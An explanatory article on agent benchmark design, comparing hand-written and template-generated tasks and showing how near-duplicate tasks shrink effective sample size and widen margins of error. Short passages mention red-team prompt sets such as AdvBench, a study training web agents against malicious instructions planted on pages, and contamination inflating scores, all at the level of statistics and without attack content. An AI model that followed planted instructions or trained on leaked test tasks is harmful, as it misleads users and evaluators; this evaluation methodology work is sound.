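# Hand-written and template-generated benchmark tasks: variety, redundancy and the reliability of agent scores

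## What a benchmark task is and the two ways of writing one

An agent benchmark is a set of test tasks for AI agents, together with the software that runs an agent on each task and scores the result. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress from year to year. Some benchmark builders write every task separately. Others write a sentence with blanks and fill them in several different ways to make several tasks. The second method produces more tasks for the same effort, but builders disagree about how much the extra tasks are worth. The disagreement is most explicit among those who test agents on websites and desktop computers.

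An AI agent is a language model, or a similar model, that works in a loop and can act on something outside itself. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the stages of the loop as observing the environment, planning, calling tools, updating memory and verifying the outcome. For a web agent, the environment is a browser. At each step the model receives the current page, as a screenshot or a text outline of its links, buttons and boxes, and replies with an action such as clicking or typing. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or runs out of steps. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 web tasks, allows 50 browser actions per task.

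A benchmark score measures a model together with the software that runs the loop, as Anthropic also notes in its guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In WebArena-Pro, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29.3% of the tasks inside one such program and 48.0% inside another, which also gave it a command line and other tools.

### The parts of a task

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on working copies of a shop, a forum and several other kinds of website. In one of its simpler tasks, the agent receives this instruction: Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The task has three parts.

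The instruction describes the goal in ordinary language, but not which buttons to press or even which section of the forum to post in.

The second part is the starting state, the condition of the websites when the agent begins. Here that is a copy of a Reddit-like forum with its existing posts and a user account for the agent. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that reset the sites to this state, so every agent can face the same forum. WebArena-Pro resets its sites before each task. Otherwise, a post that an agent wrote during one task would remain in the next and might confuse the agent or cause scoring errors.

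The third part is the checker, which decides whether the agent succeeded. For the New York question, it is a short program that finds the newest post. The post's address must contain "/f/nyc", which places it in the New York section, and its text must contain "a car in NYC". The agent can reach the right section by any route, such as the search box or a list of sections. What the agent reports about its own work doesn't matter either. In Anthropic's example, when a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, the outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

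A checker can still be wrong. A post asking "Do I need a car in New York City?" would satisfy most people but fail this check, because it doesn't contain the letters "NYC". Such mistakes are one reason benchmark builders have someone check, or validate, tasks before release.

Many tasks require the agent to find information rather than change a website, and the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and the checker accepts only "Samantha Jones". When a correct answer could take many forms, builders often use a language model to make the comparison. Kerboua and colleagues combine these methods. They write a small set of criteria for each task and count the task as solved only if the agent meets all of them.

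Other benchmarks divide a task into more parts. *ClawForge* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work through typed commands, gives each task five components: instruction, initial state, required actions, checks and difficulty. A test needs at least a goal, a starting state and a checker, and if any of these is faulty, the result means little.

### What a success rate estimates

The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the checker counts as solved. If s is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, then over n tasks

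success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

The best agent in the original WebArena experiments, built on GPT-4, solved 117 of 812 tasks, or 14.41%. On WebArena-Pro, the two best agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each solved 187 of 300, or 62.3%. The tasks differ, so the gap between the two figures is an imprecise measure of progress. A success rate also counts nearly correct work as a failure. Codex met 75.0% of the criteria in the average WebArena-Pro task, well above its success rate.

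A benchmark task, such as posting a particular question about cars in New York to a forum, stands in for the many other tasks that the builders could have written. Its purpose is to help measure whether an agent can use forums, or websites in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The test score is then an estimate of the average score over that population, so it has a margin of error. For 187 successes in 300 tasks, the standard calculation gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way, provided that the tasks are independent draws.

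*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, names the two ways of reading a score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were included. Either reading is legitimate, and NIST advises stating which one is meant. Most claims about what agents can do are claims about generalized accuracy.

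Treating benchmark tasks as a random sample is awkward, because benchmark builders do not really draw them at random from a population. The population is imaginary, and what it contains depends on how they wrote the tasks. For example, the 812 tasks in WebArena came from 241 sentences with blanks, and it is not obvious whether they should count as a sample of 812 or as something closer to a sample of 241.

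### One goal with slots, two goals without

A sentence of that kind is a template. Its blanks are slots, and each task made by filling them is an instance. A hand-written task has a goal that somebody wrote for that task alone. The table shows a WebArena template and two hand-written goals from *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that runs web agents on reconstructions of older and newer website designs.

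| Kind | Goal | Tasks that come from it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one | A Reddit account that matches the GitLab one; a GitLab account that matches the OneStopShopping one; further pairs of sites |
| Hand-written | How many sound bars are available under 150 USD? | One, with the reference answer "Two" |
| Hand-written | What is the color of the TASYL USB lightning camera adapter? | One, with the reference answer "White" |

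A builder can make another task from the template by picking another pair of sites and adjusting the checker to match, but each new task for the shop requires someone to think of something else worth asking there.

Hand-written and template-generated tasks differ in whether the builder filled a template with different values and counted each result as a separate task. The grammar can be the same in both. Anyone could turn "sound bars" and "150" into slots and produce a hundred questions about products such as headphones under 80 dollars and kettles under 40. Consistent with this, Kerboua and colleagues describe their 300 hand-written tasks as 300 templates with one instance each.

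*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes benchmarks whose builders take tasks from real requests. SWE-bench uses problem reports from software projects on GitHub, and SpreadsheetBench uses questions from user forums. The goals of these tasks resemble hand-written ones in that a person wrote each one separately, for a particular occasion.

### How two tasks can differ

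Whether two tasks are near-copies depends on how they differ. They can differ in wording, slot values, the steps needed, the skill needed or the website.

Differences in wording and slot values are the shallowest. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Apple desktop computers, has 676 tasks, four variants of each of 169 originals. Its builders first changed concrete values, so a task to create a note titled "Meeting Notes" might become one to create "Project Summary" with different text. An agent that can create the first note can presumably create the second. A language model then rephrased the instructions, and people checked that the new versions kept the original meaning.

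A new slot value sometimes changes the steps as well. Zhou and colleagues cite two instances of one WebArena template, "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook". Forking a software project means making one's own copy of it. The first goal requires a single copy. For the second, the agent has to find every project that belongs to Facebook, fork each one, and keep track of its progress. The two goals are worded similarly, but an agent could easily manage one and fail the other.

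Tasks on the same website can also require different skills. To answer the question about sound bars, the agent has to search, apply a price limit and count. The question about the camera adapter requires it to look at a product photograph, which an agent that reads only the text of a page cannot do.

The website itself can change while the job stays the same. WebArena-Pro includes two file storage applications, NextCloud and MyDrive, with different folder systems and permission rules, and an agent that has learned to use one may not be able to use the other. In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino run each of 231 goals on six versions of the websites, which gives 1,386 tasks. So a hand-written benchmark can also contain families of related tasks, though in these families the tasks share a goal and differ in the website.

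These levels are roughly ordered at best. Changing the website usually alters a task more than changing the wording, but the Facebook example shows that changing a single slot can also alter it a lot. A shared template is a reason to suspect that two tasks are near-copies, but only agents' actual results can confirm it.

### The dispute between builders

Zhou and colleagues told the annotators who wrote WebArena's goals to make each one creative, abstract enough to need more than an action or two, and phrased as a template that could be filled in several ways. The average template yielded 3.3 tasks. Other benchmarks have produced far more tasks per template. According to the comparison in WebArena-Pro, the workplace benchmark WorkArena has 19,912 instances of 33 templates, or about 600 per template.

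Ishmam and Marino rejected templates entirely because, they write, templates "introduce redundant and incremental variations". Kerboua and colleagues object more cautiously, writing that filling a small set of templates many times "may lead to a less diverse evaluation". Both benchmarks date from 2026, but the field has not settled on one method. MacAgentBench, which has four variants per original task, and ClawForge, which generates its tasks from 17 families of scenarios, appeared the same year.

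The objection is plausible for a reworded instruction to create a note, but much weaker for the pair of forking tasks. A second instance is redundant to the extent that an agent's result on the first predicts its result on the second. A count of templates can show where to look for such redundancy, but not how often it occurs.

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. NIST keeps the data for its new testing programme away from developers to reduce that risk, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). One leaked task may also raise scores on other tasks from the same template, because a model that has trained on one instance has seen most of what the others look like.

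How much information does a second or tenth near-copy of a task add to a success rate? Do near-copies have uses that a single task doesn't, such as showing whether an agent succeeded by luck? And since a faulty goal or checker spoils a task whether it is hand-written or template-generated, who besides the author should check the tasks?

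## How one template becomes many tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's templates and chose the values for their slots. How much a second instance of a template adds to the first depends largely on those values.

### From a website to a set of tasks

WebArena's task writers first spent a few minutes exploring a website. The sites closely copy familiar ones, so most writers quickly understood what a user could do there. Zhou and colleagues also gave the writers a list of sample goals and a prompt for asking ChatGPT for ideas.

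The writer then composes a goal. "Click the science subreddit" is too simple, but posting a greeting there is acceptable because the agent has to find the subreddit, fill in a form and submit it. Creating an account is an obvious task, so the instructions suggest adding a constraint, as in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one."

Next, the writer turns "Reddit" and "GitLab" into slots and supplies several pairs of sites to fill them. Because the writer picks the values by hand, they can leave out combinations that make no sense.

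Finally, each instance needs a checker. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The checker searches the agent's answer for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". A task with another phone number could use the same kind of comparison, but somebody would have to look up the new customer. For questions like this, two people worked out each reference answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. For tasks that change a website, three of the paper's authors wrote programs to inspect the result.

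In this way, 241 templates became 812 tasks. Zhou and colleagues argue that instances of one template are alike mainly in their general meaning and can have "distinct execution traces", meaning that the agent may have to take different actions in each. The account template supports this, since Reddit and GitLab have different sign-up forms and keep a user's details on different pages.

Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that tasks from one template usually involve similar reasoning and planning. An agent with a bad plan could therefore fail every instance of a template, even if the clicks differ. To measure human performance, they gave five graduate students one task from each of 170 templates, which is reasonable if one instance can roughly represent the others.

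### Slot values that change the solution

Changing a slot value does not always change the steps of the solution. An agent that can look up one customer by phone number can look up another the same way, changing only the number it types and the answer it reports.

Other values add steps, as in the pair "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook". For the second goal, the agent must first find Facebook's account in the site's "Users" section. The GPT-4 agent that Zhou and colleagues tested never reached that section, so it failed at a step that the metaseq goal doesn't include.

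A slot's value can even make the goal impossible. WebArena deliberately includes some impossible tasks, such as a request for the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't give, so the correct response is "N/A". If a template had a slot for the detail to look up, its instances could test two quite different abilities, finding the answer and reporting that it is missing. The best GPT-4 agent handled 44.44% of the impossible tasks correctly but only 13.02% of the possible ones.

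Makers of psychological and educational tests have worked on the same problem for decades. They also fill templates to produce test questions, or items, in bulk, which they call automatic item generation. *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* attributes their terms for the two kinds of change to the researcher Irvine. Radicals are features that affect an item's difficulty or other measurement properties, while incidentals are surface features that don't.

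Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026), in *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, give the example of a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The exact digits are incidentals, as long as the test maker leaves out easy numbers such as 11 and 222. Items that differ only in their incidentals are clones. The customer's phone number is probably an incidental, while the change from one project to all of Facebook's projects is a radical.

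Calling a feature incidental, meaning that it doesn't affect difficulty, is only a guess until somebody tests it. Jahn and colleagues study figumem, a memory test in which people see 20 framed emblems for one minute and then have to say which frame belonged to which emblem. A program shuffles the pairs and their positions, which shouldn't affect the difficulty. But in an earlier study, two versions that differed only in the shuffling had predicted scores 0.74 points (6.82%) apart, and at a harder setting the gap was 1.11 points (12.36%). In their own data, Jahn and colleagues found that the shuffling had little effect.

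Experts are not reliable judges of difficulty either. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews studies that compared experts' predictions with the measured difficulty of items. The correlations ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. A benchmark builder who declares two instances equivalent or different without testing them may well be wrong.

A template can vary in both ways at once. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained web agents to resist malicious instructions planted on web pages, and tested them on 150 form-filling tasks from ten templates. In one template, the agent works out how many whole packs of a product to buy. In others, it chooses the cheapest table row that meets every condition. Each template has a low and a high difficulty tier. Before training, the agent completed 83.0% of the low-tier tasks and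 63.4% of the high-tier ones, so the tier behaves like a radical.

Many of the other differences are small. Hashmi and colleagues describe 50 of the 150 tasks as close variants of eight parent tasks. One template, about the priority of returned goods, accounts for 29 tasks and nearly a fifth of the overall score, while five others account for ten tasks each.

### Three ways to recognise near-duplicates

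The easiest method is to compare the wording of two goals. One simple measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both goals by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same set of words. The table gives this score for three pairs. The middle pair comes from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), which describes a system that generates web tasks.

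| Two goals from one template | Shared words | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one / Create a GitLab account identical to my OneStopShopping one | 8 of 10 (0.80) | Both websites, with their pages and forms |
| Browse the General section to find a post containing urban exploration / Browse the Off-Topic section to find a post containing analog photography | 8 of 14 (0.57) | Only the section and the topic |
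| Fork metaseq / Fork all repos from Facebook | 1 of 6 (0.17) | Extra steps to find Facebook's projects and copy each one |

The measure ranks the first two pairs in the wrong order. The account goals share more words than the browsing goals, but they send the agent to different websites, while the browsing goals need the same steps. A more refined text measure might do better, but it would still compare only the instructions. Hashmi and colleagues used text similarity, with a threshold of 0.8, to discourage a model from repeatedly proposing the same training tasks. They warn that grouping tasks this way "does not establish semantic diversity".

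A second method is to compare the actions that solve each task. The tester records a successful run of each, replaces details such as "General" and "Off-Topic" with a shared placeholder, and checks whether the same kinds of action occur in the same order. This would group the two browsing goals but separate the two forking goals. The result depends partly on which runs the tester records, because a goal can often be reached in more than one way.

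Action sequences also don't show the reasoning behind them. In AdvSim2Real, the reference solutions take four or eight actions both for the cheapest-row tasks and for tasks in which the agent follows a reference from one record to another. The agent fills in a form and submits it in both groups, so the action sequences look much alike. But when Hashmi and colleagues ran four versions of their agent in a real browser, none of them solved a cheapest-row task in 60 attempts each. On the record-following tasks, the success rate rose by 27.2 percentage points from the first version to the last.

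The third method uses results like these to measure how well success on one task predicts success on another. Suppose that many agents attempt tasks A and B, and half of them solve each. If the tasks are unrelated, about a quarter of the agents will solve both, since ½ × ½ = ¼. If B is a perfect copy of A, the same half will solve both. The difference

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

is then 0 for unrelated tasks and 0.25 for perfect copies.

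Strong agents solve more tasks of every kind, so results on almost any two tasks will be somewhat correlated across a mixed group of agents. It is fairer to compare agents of similar overall ability. If success on A still predicts success on B within such a group, the tasks have something more specific in common. Test theorists call this local dependence. Sommer and Arendasy warn that giving a person several clones in one session creates local dependence and biases the estimate of that person's ability.

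Two tasks can be equally difficult without being near-duplicates. If half of the agents solve A and the other half solve B, the tasks are equally difficult but test different things. Test makers sometimes want pairs of items with the same difficulty but different radicals, so they can replace one with the other without repeating its content.

Agent benchmarks are well suited to this third method because every agent normally attempts every task. Jahn and colleagues explain that researchers can isolate the effect of an incidental only when everyone sees the same items. If each person gets a different set, the effect of an item cannot be separated from that person's particular reaction to it.

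Still, the answer depends on the agents and the checker. In the browser test, the twenty cheapest-row tasks look identical because every attempt at them failed, but we can't tell which tasks are alike when all agents fail them or all agents solve them. Hashmi and colleagues also ran the same agents on simulated web pages, with a language model as the judge. The results there were no longer uniform, with agents passing between 40.0% and 58.3% of the attempts.

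The third method therefore requires a fair number of agents with different abilities. Comparing text or actions is more useful as a first pass, before many agents have run. A shared template can also be misleading, because in WebArena the agents often solved just one instance of a template and failed the rest.

### Why builders still use templates

The obvious reason to use templates is that they save work. Sommer and Arendasy say the traditional way of making tests, in which experts write and review one item at a time, is a bottleneck and can't be scaled up. With a template, a task writer can learn a website, think of a goal and design a checker once, then reuse that work for several tasks.

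Templates may save only a modest amount of work. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used WebArena's websites and template method to build a benchmark of tedious jobs, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. They wrote 117 templates and filled each an average of about 4.5 times, for 532 tasks. The work involved ten people and took more than 300 hours, or at least 34 minutes per task. Templates did not remove the need for testing, because many ambiguities came to light only when an agent attempted a task. The team went through several rounds of running agents, studying the errors and revising the tasks.

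Another reason Miyai and colleagues kept templates was to compare an agent's performance across tasks that are similar in meaning but require different actions. Unrelated goals are much less useful for this, because when an agent solves one and fails another, almost anything could explain the difference.

Templates also make answers easier to produce when a function can compute them. In AdvSim2Real, each page contains the records and rules that determine the correct entries. For the task about packs, the answer is the number of units needed divided by the pack size, rounded up. An order of 50 units in packs of 12 needs 5 packs, and a short function can compute the answer for any other pair of numbers. WebArena's questions about customers and orders can't be answered this way, so people had to find the answers on the sites. However, one mistake in a function can make the answers wrong in every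 instance, whereas a mistake in looking up an answer affects only one task.

Finally, a builder can make new instances when the old ones have become too familiar. Questions in exams such as the Test of English as a Foreign Language become familiar because so many people see them each year. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* gives this as a reason to generate items by computer. In an agent benchmark, new slot values make memorised answers useless, but they offer less protection against an agent that has learned how to solve the template.

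Language models can now carry out most of WebArena's procedure for writing tasks. Lù and Reddy adapted its instructions for a model, including the requirement to write goals as templates with slots. The model plays an invented person, such as a graphic designer or a biomedical researcher, explores a website for up to 20 steps, and then writes two goals. With 250 such people and six websites, the system produced 3,000 tasks. The model also writes a hint about what success looks like, and a language model uses the hint, in place of a programmed checker, to judge the agent's attempt. Lù and Reddy train agents on these tasks but still test the agents on existing benchmarks, including WebArena's human-written tasks.

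## How near-duplicates reduce the precision of a score

The best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena experiments solved 14.41% of 812 tasks, which came from 241 templates. If the tasks were all unrelated, the standard error of that score would be 1.2 percentage points. If every instance of a template were a perfect copy of the others, there would be only 241 separate results, and the standard error would be about 2.3 points. (The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would be off because the builder happened to write these tasks and not others. A 95% margin is about twice as large.)

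Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Applied to a benchmark, their correction depends on how many instances each template has and how similar the results are within a template.

### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has k templates with m instances each, so n = km tasks, and one agent attempts all of them. Each result is 1 or 0 and has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.

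The variance of the total number of successes is the sum of the n separate variances, plus a covariance for each ordered pair of tasks. Assume that results on different templates are unrelated, so those pairs add nothing. Two instances of the same template have correlation ρ, so each of those pairs adds ρσ². Every task has m − 1 partners in its own template, which makes n(m − 1) such pairs. The success rate is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n²:

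variance of the success rate = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance for n unrelated tasks. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

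The correlation ρ, called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates. If ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is n, the full number of tasks. If ρ = 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is n/m = k, equivalent to one task per template.

For values in between, the first few instances of a template add the most precision. The table shows how many unrelated tasks would give the same precision as one template.

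| Instances per template | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The last row is the limit, 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same limit for a different kind of cluster, repeated ratings of one item by a language model. On one dataset, ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt.

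Differences in difficulty between templates increase ρ. Suppose half of the templates are easy and an agent solves 90% of their instances, while the other half are hard and it solves 10%. Then ρ is 0.64, even if the instances of a template have nothing in common apart from their difficulty. This reflects real uncertainty in the score, because another builder might have written more of the easy templates, and the score would then have been higher.

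Templates rarely have equal numbers of instances. When the numbers differ, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared template sizes divided by n, so a few oversized templates can greatly reduce the score's precision. For ten tasks split 8, 1 and 1 between three templates, m is 6.6, twice the plain average of 3.3.

### Clustered standard errors

A tester can also skip ρ and work directly from the results. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a formula from the social sciences:

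SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ].

SE is the ordinary standard error, which treats all n tasks as unrelated. The score of task i in cluster c is s_{i,c}, and s̄ is the average score over the whole benchmark. The triple sum takes each pair of different tasks in the same cluster, multiplies their scores' differences from s̄, and adds up the products. Dividing by n² puts the total on the scale of the squared standard error.

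The product is positive if the agent solves both tasks in a pair or fails both, and negative if it solves only one. For an agent with an average of 43%, a template with ten instances adds 29.2 to the triple sum if the agent solves all ten and 16.6 if it fails all ten. If the agent solves four, close to its average, the template subtracts 2.3. Uniform results within templates therefore widen the margin, while mixed results barely change it.

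Miller measured the effect on three question-answering tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. RACE-H, another reading test, also has several questions per passage, but they barely overlap in what they measure, and the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The square of the ratio estimates the design effect, so MGSM's is about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.28. Its 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones.

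Using the formula requires deciding which tasks belong to the same cluster. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a benchmark about designing transistors on thin flakes of material, has 128 tasks. Grouping tasks with the same specification gives 104 clusters, while grouping those with the same source image gives 82. Linking tasks that share either one gives 61 clusters, the largest of which contains 31 tasks. The same choice arises in web benchmarks, where two tasks can share a template, a website or an author.

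It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations with several texts per person and found that analytic intervals were accurate only after adjustments to both the sample size and the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom determine how many standard errors make up a 95% margin. With 69 templates the margin is 2.0 standard errors, close to the usual 1.96, but with 12 it is 2.2.

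### WorkBench: 690 tasks from 69 templates

*WorkBench* (Styles et al., 2024) tests agents on office work such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. The agent has 26 tools for reading and changing five small databases, including a calendar, an inbox and a list of customers. For each of 69 templates, the team wrote a function that computes the correct final state of the databases, then made ten tasks from the template. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, solved 43% of the 690 tasks.

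Styles and colleagues also looked at each template separately and found that GPT-4 solved all or none of the ten instances in only 15 of the 69 templates. They concluded that "tasks within a template are sufficiently diverse to evaluate agent performance".

The instances of a template aren't perfect copies of one another. If they were, GPT-4 would have either solved all ten or failed all ten for every one of the 69 templates, and it did so for only 15. But 15 is more than fifty times the number that unrelated tasks would be expected to produce. If each task were an independent draw with a 43% chance of success, the chance of failing all ten instances of a template would be 0.57¹⁰, or 0.36%, and the chance of solving all ten would be 0.43¹⁰, or 0.02%. Over 69 templates, the expected number of such templates would be 0.26.

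Styles and colleagues do not estimate ρ, but the published counts are enough for a rough calculation. Assume that each template has its own underlying success rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of successes per template then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. With an average of 43%, it predicts 15 all-or-nothing templates when ρ is about 0.36. The rest follows from the formulas above:

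- The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.36, or about 4.2.
- The effective sample size is 690 / 4.2, or about 163 tasks.
- The standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, and the 95% margin from 3.7 to about 7.6 points either way.

This value of ρ depends on a single count and on the assumed shape of the distribution. A very different assumption gives a smaller value. If GPT-4's true success rate was exactly 0% or 100% on each of the 15 templates and the same across the other 54, ρ is about 0.2 or more, depending on how many of the 15 were failures. At 0.2, the benchmark has about 245 effective tasks and a standard error of 3.2 points. The full results for each template would give a better estimate than either assumption.

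Some of the variety within templates comes from slot values that change what the agent has to do. One task asks the agent to book a half-hour catch-up with a colleague named Akira, unless the user has met Akira within the past week. The database contains such a meeting, so the correct response is to do nothing. With another name in the slot, the agent might have to find a free time and create an event. GPT-4 was correct on 75% of the 122 tasks that required no action but on only 36% of the others. If ρ is well below 1 in WorkBench, slots like this one are probably part of the reason.

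### DiagnosticIQ: 6,690 questions from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has far more questions per source. These are multiple-choice questions about industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. They don't involve an agent, but the method used to produce them is much like filling in a template.

The questions come from 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring software. Each rule lists faults or repairs to check when certain conditions on sensor readings hold. A program splits each rule's conditions into the separate situations that would trigger it, so "(A or B) and C" becomes "A and C" and "B and C". For a selection question, the program shows one of these situations, takes an action from the rule as the correct answer, and draws the wrong answers from other rules. In an elimination question, the model instead has to find the action that doesn't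 belong to the rule. Ten question wordings add some surface variety. The result is 6,690 questions, or about 57 per rule.

The paper's clustering analysis nevertheless uses an average of 45 questions per rule, because it covers only the 5,180 selection questions and leaves out the elimination questions. Dividing 5,180 by 118 rules gives 44, but the paper's comparison of models by rule includes 116 rules, which gives 45.

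De Silva and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 across models, with a mean of 0.896. With 45 questions per rule, the design effect is about 40, so 5,180 questions have an effective sample size of about 130. Questions after the first for each rule would therefore add almost nothing to the score's precision.

Several of their other results are inconsistent with a ρ of 0.9. For a model with 75% accuracy, a ρ that high would mean a standard deviation of about 0.41 in accuracy across rules, but the average they observed was 0.222. It would also put most rules at exactly 0% or 100%, but only 7.3% of rule-model combinations were at either. Their confidence intervals with the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, not 40. The standard deviation and the intervals both point to a ρ of around 0.2 and an effective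 sample of around 500 questions. This recalculation isn't in the paper.

One possible explanation is that De Silva and colleagues put the wrong kind of intraclass correlation into the design effect formula. The formula requires the correlation between single questions, but they may have used the kind that measures how reliably the average of all 45 questions captures a model's accuracy on a rule. When the first is 0.2, the second is 45 × 0.2 / (1 + 44 × 0.2), or 0.92.

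Even so, 500 is less than a tenth of 5,180, and the correction matters for the ranking. The three leading models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one analysis, De Silva and colleagues gave the models Elo ratings, as used in chess, based on the questions that one model in a pair answered correctly and the other did not. Claude's 95% interval, 1711 to 1742, lay entirely above GPT-5.4's, 1678 to 1708, but the team had calculated these intervals by resampling questions as if they were unrelated. When they compared accuracy using the rule as the unit instead of the question, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly.

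Clustering made less difference to the conclusion about the top two models. A test that treated all questions as independent gave p = 0.15, already above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test that grouped questions by rule gave p = 0.51. These tests use the results directly, so they don't depend on the doubtful value of ρ.

### Red-team prompts and zero failures

In a red-team test, people or programs send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A developer might report that a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), this result would put the true rate of harmful answers below 0.57% with 95% confidence, as long as the prompts are independent.

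But builders produce such prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. Kaur calculates the design effect for two cases, both with a ρ of 0.1, which is an illustrative value that Kaur did not measure in any real prompt set. With ten prompts per family, the design effect is 1.9. With 25, it is 3.4, and the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for the upper limit and warns that putting the smaller sample into the formula is only a first approximation. Kaur doesn't carry out this calculation, but if the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, the beta-binomial model would raise the upper limit from 0.57% to about 1.2%, while the first approximation would raise it to 1.9%. With either method, a clean result rules out less than it seems to, because a model that refuses one phrasing will often refuse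 its paraphrases too.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, for which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate across all 1,640 answers from the card.

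### If only these templates matter

The usual objection is that the templates are not a sample. If they are exactly the jobs somebody cares about, there is no need to account for other templates the builder might have chosen. Some of those jobs are harder than others, but that variation is not sampling error.

Some benchmark builders limit their claims to new instances of a fixed set of tasks or templates. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark for precise image editing, treats its list of editing tasks as fixed "rather than a random sample". Its margins of error show how much a score might change with new problems for the same tasks. *AstroMemBench* (2026), which tests memory systems for spacecraft agents, has 140 templates with 16 instances each. It computes confidence intervals by resampling instances within each template, which keeps the set of templates fixed. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026),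 in *SCOPER*, built a test of household robots from 35 basic templates with ten instances each, plus longer tasks that combine them. They tuned their own agent on other instances of the same templates, so they say the results measure generalisation to new instances.

When the templates are fixed, the part of the variation that lies between them drops out. The variance of the score becomes (1 − ρ)σ²/n, which is smaller than the ordinary formula gives. For GPT-4 on WorkBench, with the rough ρ of 0.36, the standard error depends on the claim:

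| Claim about GPT-4's 43% | What could have been different | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| It holds for these 690 tasks | Nothing about the tasks | 0, apart from variation between runs |
| It holds for new instances of these 69 templates | The slot values | 1.5 points |
| It holds for office tasks that another team might write as templates | The templates and the slot values | 3.9 points |

The ordinary figure of 1.9 points doesn't fit any of these claims, because it is too large for new instances of the same templates and too small for new templates.

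The reply is convincing when the list of templates is complete. A company that runs exactly the 118 monitoring rules in DiagnosticIQ has no interest in how an agent would handle other rules. The reply is much less convincing for WorkBench, where Styles and colleagues want to know how well agents carry out "common business activities". The 69 templates are examples of those activities, and a different team would have written different ones.

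A harder objection is that benchmark templates aren't drawn at random from a larger population of tasks, so a margin of error that treats them as random isn't fully justified. *IBBench-Light* (2026), which tests how models respond to outside instructions mid-task, has 12 variants of each of 12 base tasks. Its analysis resamples the base tasks, keeping each one's variants together, but the paper cautions that these designed samples "do not support population coverage claims".

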